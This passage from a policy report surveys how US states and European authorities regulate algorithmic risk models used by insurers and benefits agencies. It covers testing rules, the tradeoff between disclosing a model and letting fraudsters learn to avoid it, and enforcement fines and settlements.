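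The state does enforce rules on internal controls. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to keep an inventory of their models, monitor them for declining performance and make the board responsible for oversight. It has covered life insurers since November 2023, and car and health insurers since October 2025. Health insurers must also give a clinician final responsibility for any denial of care. The regulation does not cover home insurers, so a claims model like the one alleged in the State Farm case would be subject only to the general ban in the 2021 law.

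The regulation requires insurers to correct unfair discrimination that they detect through the state's tests, but those tests don't exist yet. An insurer could therefore comply without knowing whether its model treats any group unfairly.

A newer Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, will not fill the gap. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as already compliant. It replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect, and drops that law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law instead gives people an explanation after an adverse decision and a chance to have a human reconsider it. It excludes technology used for fraud prevention, and most of it doesn't apply to hospitals bound by federal health-privacy rules.

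### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

Other states have mostly followed a model bulletin that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted in December 2023. The Connecticut Insurance Department's version, *Bulletin No. MC-25* (2024), reminds insurers that decisions supported by AI must comply with existing law on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. It also describes how the department expects insurers to govern their AI, but it sets no limit on gaps between groups.

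Connecticut may soon require insurers to test the AI they use in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, reports that the proposal would also require insurers to be able to stop unauthorised actions by AI. Covering claims would be a useful step beyond Colorado's draft. The NAIC is also expanding a pilot for evaluating insurers' use of AI, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

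### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

Agencies often refuse to release details of their models, arguing that fraudsters would learn how to avoid being flagged. This worry is reasonable for inputs that applicants supply and can fake, such as a phone number or a stated rent. It is much weaker for inputs that the agency records itself, such as the amount of benefit it already pays someone. The risk also depends on which details the agency discloses.

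| What the agency discloses | Value to a fraudster | Value to an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights and threshold | High if inputs are easy to fake | Allows a full test of the model |
| List of inputs | Moderate | Helps to identify proxies |
| False negative rates by group | Some, as they show which stolen identity is safest | Show whose fraud or mistakes the model misses |
| False positive rates by group | Little | Show how often honest people are wrongly flagged |

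False positive rates by group are the most important figures for punitive screening, and an agency that publishes only these rates reveals very little about how its model works. The usual argument for secrecy therefore doesn't justify withholding them.

One argument for outside audits is that some agencies have checked their own models badly. For example, the Swedish benefits agency's own fairness procedure would have passed a model that journalists later found wrongly flagged women far more often than men.

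In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible benefit and tax fraud. The state had defended keeping the risk model secret by arguing that people could change their behaviour if they knew how it worked. The court ruled that, without more openness and other safeguards, the law allowed too great an intrusion into private life.

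The French agency's decision to publish its model's code in January 2026 will provide some evidence on whether publication helps fraudsters avoid detection. If the model finds fewer overpayments in the same kinds of household after publication, claimants may have learned to avoid it. But many of the model's inputs come from the agency's own records, so the absence of a drop would be little evidence that a bank could safely publish a model that relies on what applicants type into a form.

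Confidential inspection is a possible compromise, but the public still needs to see the results. Colorado's 2021 law lets the insurance commissioner examine any insurer's model, but it keeps the insurer's filings out of public records and bars their use as evidence in private lawsuits. The commissioner may publish combined or anonymised figures. In Britain, the IMA reviewed DWP's advances model confidentially, and claimants learned no new error rates from it.

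### Enforcement so far

The Dutch data protection authority has imposed the clearest penalties. In 2021 it fined the tax authorities €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data in the childcare-benefits system, and in 2022 it fined them €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines concerned how the tax authorities had used personal data, and neither required proof that the model's error rates differed between groups. The Swedish regulator closed its inquiry without ruling on discrimination once the agency stopped using its model.

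American states can still act on unequal effects. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts, including that it had failed to test its lending models for such effects. The state alleged that one input, the default rate at an applicant's college, disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The same reasoning could also apply to a proxy in an insurer's claims model.

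Enforcement of Colorado's new AI law will probably be lenient at first. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties, and companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general acts. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber wants a binding delay of at least a year.

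In the EU, breaches of the high-risk rules will eventually carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms. Each member state will decide how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefits agency may face a fine in one country but not in another.
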